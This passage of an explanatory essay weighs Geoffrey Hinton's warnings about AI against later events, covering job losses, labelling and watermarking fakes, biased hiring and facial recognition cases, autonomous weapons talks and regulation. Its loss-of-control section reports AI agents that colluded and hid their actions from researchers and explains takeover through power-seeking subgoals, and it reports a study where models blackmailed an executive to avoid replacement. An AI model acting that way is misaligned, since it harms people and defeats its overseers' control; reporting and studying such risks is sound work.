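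This finding has limits. The people in the study were near the end of their working lives, and a 24-year-old doesn't have the option of retiring. Retirement also ends the pressure to look for work, which is a relief in itself. And the study measured how satisfied people were, which is related to how much others value them but isn't the same thing.

### How the warning hardened, and Jensen Huang's objections

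By 2025, Hinton had moved from the doubts he expressed in 2023 to forecasting unemployment. In June he told Bartlett that for mundane intellectual labour AI "is just going to replace everybody", and in September he predicted "massive unemployment" in his Financial Times interview. In November he explained his reasoning to the American senator Bernie Sanders. He said technology companies were investing roughly a trillion dollars in data centres and chips, and one of the main ways to earn it back was to sell AI that does workers' jobs more cheaply.

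This is a good argument about what investors want, but they may not get it. Investors have often lost money on ventures that failed, and an AI company can also earn money by selling tools to people who keep their jobs.

Fortune returned to Hinton's conversation with Sanders in August 2026. Fore's article, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, led with a prediction of mass unemployment, but its quotations are from the previous November and are more hedged than the headline. Hinton said mass unemployment seemed very likely "to a large number of people", and compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, where one can see a year or two ahead but has "no idea" about ten years out. He expected AI to create some jobs, but far fewer than it eliminates.

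Hinton's nearest dated forecast came at the end of 2025, when he said he expected AI to gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" during 2026 (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*). Employers may not use that ability, so the absence of mass unemployment doesn't refute the forecast. By June 2026, he was sorting occupations by how elastic their markets are, and he sounded more careful than he had the year before.

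In May 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned that half of all junior office jobs could disappear within five years and that unemployment might reach 20%. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he has since walked this back. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market.

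Hinton's most prominent opponent on jobs is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang argues that a job's purpose involves many tasks and remains when AI takes over some of them. His example is radiology, where he says hospitals had a backlog of patients, so faster scanning let them admit more people and hire more staff. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he called the idea that AI will destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense".

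Huang and Hinton now explain radiology in almost the same way, but they disagree about how many other occupations are like it. Hinton had already told Bartlett that in some jobs a more efficient worker just means more gets done, but "most jobs, I think, are not like that". Neither man has offered a count. Huang needs one as much as Hinton does, because a job can keep its purpose while the number of people doing it falls by four fifths. The niece's health service, for example, still answers its complaints. Huang also sells the chips AI runs on, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to want evidence from him.

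In September 2026, Huang criticized Hinton by name on Ezra Klein's podcast. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said. "Enough predictions." The first claim is false, because Hinton's forecast about reasoning has held up well. Huang also makes a prediction himself, of "a whole bunch of new jobs". He made a better point about the harm a mistaken forecast can do, saying that alarm about AI could scare young people away from college because they fear for their job prospects (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). A radiologist similarly told Fortune that talk of replacement may deter medical students from a specialty that is short of doctors. The payroll data suggest that some young people have reason to worry, but they are little help in choosing another career.

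Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), his reply addressed his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, which Huang had also attacked, but not jobs. Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The same defence works for his *60 Minutes* warning, where he named unemployment as a risk and gave no date. It works less well for his description of "massive unemployment" as "what's actually going to happen", and not at all for his advice about radiologists, which he had called completely obvious.

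## Fake news, bias, battlefield robots and loss of control since 2023

*60 Minutes* covered fake news, bias and battlefield robots in a single narrated sentence. Hinton had said more about all three at the Collision conference in June 2023. He thought bias was fairly easy to fix, doubted that anyone could mark every fake, and saw no way to stop armies from building battlefield robots.

### Fake news

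Hinton compared deceptive AI content to counterfeit money. Governments make it a crime to knowingly use or keep forged notes, and he wanted something similar for AI content that deliberately misleads people, CTV News reported. He thought it "important to mark everything fake as fake", according to Engadget's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced good AI will triumph* (2023), but wasn't sure this was possible.

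The comparison with counterfeit money suggests marking genuine content, whereas Hinton proposed labelling AI content. Central banks don't rely on forgers to mark their notes. They put watermarks and metal threads in genuine ones, and shopkeepers check for those. Companies that obey the law would follow a labelling rule, but a propagandist could use software that adds no label. The rule could even help the propagandist a little if people came to assume that anything unlabelled is real.

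Governments have nevertheless mostly chosen to require labels on AI-generated content. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to make their generative AI's output detectable by machine. It also requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these requirements, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market a few more months to add the machine-readable marks.

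Marking can work well when the maker of the software cooperates. Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues proposed one method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two groups, and the software nudges the model towards one of them. If the groups are equal in size, an unmarked passage of 200 words should contain about 100 from the favoured group, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A passage with 140 is nearly six standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But the test can't detect text from a model that never applied the rule, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal.

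People can't reliably detect fakes by looking or listening carefully. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested this with cloned voices in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). Listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and they correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The study didn't test whether fakes change people's beliefs or votes, which is harder to measure.

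### Bias in hiring and policing

Hinton accepted that bias was already doing harm, but called it "relatively easy to fix compared to all the other things", as Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Existential risk of AI is 'not just science fiction'*. He reasoned that engineers can freeze a system, analyse how it behaves, and adjust it. His target was a new system "significantly less biased than what it's replacing", rather than one free of bias.

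A frozen program is easier to test for bias than a manager, who may behave differently when watched and can't judge the same application twice with a fresh mind. An auditor can give the program thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age, count how often the verdict changes, and repeat the test after each correction.

Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, had objected to Hinton's priorities in May 2023. She told O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that discrimination, hate language and non-consensual pornography were "actively harming people" while he worried about "something farther off". She was also upset that he had not spoken out while he held a powerful position at Google, especially after 2020, when the company forced out Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had studied the harms of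 language models. Google later forced Mitchell out too.

Eight weeks later, at Collision, Hinton did include bias in his list of harms. But Mitchell's objection still applies to the word "easy". If engineers can easily correct bias, it is unclear why people keep suffering from it. Two sets of court cases suggest this is partly because the people with the power to examine a system often have little reason to do so or lack the data.

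In the hiring case, *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's recruitment software discriminated against them by race, sex, age and disability. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California law go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court on 10 November to stop the applicants from suing as a group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

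Workday argues that it is only a software vendor and that employers decide whom to reject. Its three disputed features compare an applicant's details with a vacancy or point recruiters to past applicants, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. The company says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence. The useful comparison is between the rates for older and younger applicants.

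Nobody in the case seems to have that comparison. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged doesn't include it. Hinton's remedy depends on this information. Engineers can freeze a program and test it with invented applications, but they can't show that it treats real people better than recruiters did without records of how each group fared under both.

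His target also doesn't account for scale. Suppose recruiters at ten employers each wrongly reject a good older applicant half the time, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject the applicant is about 0.1%. Now suppose they all defer to one program that wrongly rejects 40% of such applicants and gives the same verdict everywhere. The program is less biased than the recruiters, but the chance of rejection by all ten employers rises to 40%. Real employers are somewhere between these extremes, since Workday's customers configure the features separately and their recruiters can disagree with the software.

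Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after facial recognition software matched his face to the suspect's. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether he is liable.

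Osorio's suit alleges a false match and a poor investigation, not racial bias. But in 2019 the American standards institute NIST found that many algorithms falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones when comparing two photographs. Newer algorithms may do better, but even an unbiased one can mislead the police when they search a large collection. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million and the police search ten million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches. All ten will look like the suspect, so an officer who checks by eye may well feel reassured.

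Osorio is one of several people in this position. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology by June 2026. One was the arrest of Richard Dillon, who had told the police he was over 300 miles from the crime. A woman named Lipps spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because suspects who never learn that the police used the software can't complain about it.

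Correcting the algorithm would not have been enough in Florence. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department already had a policy that a match is only a lead and can't establish who someone is. If so, the detective didn't follow a sensible rule.

### Battlefield robots

Hinton was most pessimistic about battlefield robots. "Defence departments are going to build them," he said at Collision, and he didn't see how anyone could stop them. He added that armies and their suppliers might "love" wars in which the casualties are replaceable machines. He hoped for a treaty like the Geneva Conventions soon, but feared governments would act only after seeing "just how awful" the robots were.

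An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Many military drones don't meet that definition, because a pilot steers them remotely. Neither does software that suggests targets to an officer, who decides whether to attack. The difference matters legally and morally, because a person who makes the decision can be held responsible. In practice, the difference can become very small if the officer has only a few seconds for each suggestion and no independent way to check it.

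Governments discussed such weapons in Geneva for a week in November 2026. On 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether the accord would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

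The talks ended this way largely because they took place under a weapons convention that decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member countries can block an agreement. Supporters of a landmine ban had the same problem under the same convention in the 1990s, so they went outside it and negotiated a treaty among willing countries in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Countries that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could do the same. Such a treaty might make the weapons less respectable, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to build them. Several of Russia's neighbours also gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they felt threatened.

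The Pentagon is organising for a war with many more drones. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and drew on Ukraine's experience of adapting quickly. The command is to both buy and use equipment, so that soldiers and engineers can improve the machines together.

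The officials in charge of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command wrote in a memo of 30 November that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. They plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. Such a command needs authorization from Congress, but they added that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

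Despite its name, the command has an approved mission to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities", which include remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons. Its creation therefore supports Hinton's general expectation about defence departments more than his specific fear. As for that fear, activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. That leaves some time for the early treaty he wanted, though two more years of talks will take up much of it.

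### Loss of control

By September 2026 Hinton was explaining the danger of an AI takeover mainly through subgoals, the intermediate aims a system works out for itself to reach the goal people gave it. He had made the central point at Collision, where he said control is useful for almost any purpose, so a capable system is likely to seek it even if no one programs it to want power.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example Hinton gave The Atlantic, of an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, he said, while a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton doesn't think this understanding is enough, because understanding what people want isn't the same as caring about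 it, and at present AI systems mainly aim "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models and runs Cohere, a company Hinton has invested in. In 2023 he told O'Brien that such fears rely on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning", and that talk of extinction harms practical policy efforts. Part of this serious objection has become less convincing since July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hinton points out that the agents worked together and hid what they were doing from the researchers.

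But those agents had instructions to exploit a software flaw. They used means people had not approved to pursue a goal people had set, which is the first half of Hinton's argument. The second half, that a system would go on to remove people or permanently take power from them, is still an inference. Gomez's complaint about leaps applies to that step, although the leap is smaller now than when he made the complaint.

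### His requests for experiments and regulation

Of the requests that Pelley reported, the call for experiments has seen the most progress. At the Collision conference, Hinton had asked developers to study how AI might go wrong before it became extremely intelligent, and to put more resources into preventing a takeover. In November 2023, a month after the broadcast, Britain set up a state institute to test advanced models. Developers now also run the kind of experiments he described. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated business, where many of them blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It remains unclear whether companies spend enough on such work, and Hinton still wants the government to have independent evaluators who test the models.

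Regulation has advanced less evenly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets EU officials evaluate those models. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. Drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug, and Hinton said this comparison persuaded American lawmakers when he helped brief senators in September 2026.

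Hinton told The Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Leading AI companies had by then backed Anthropic's call to slow the development of the most advanced models, which he considered better than nothing but not enough. After the briefing, he told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures.
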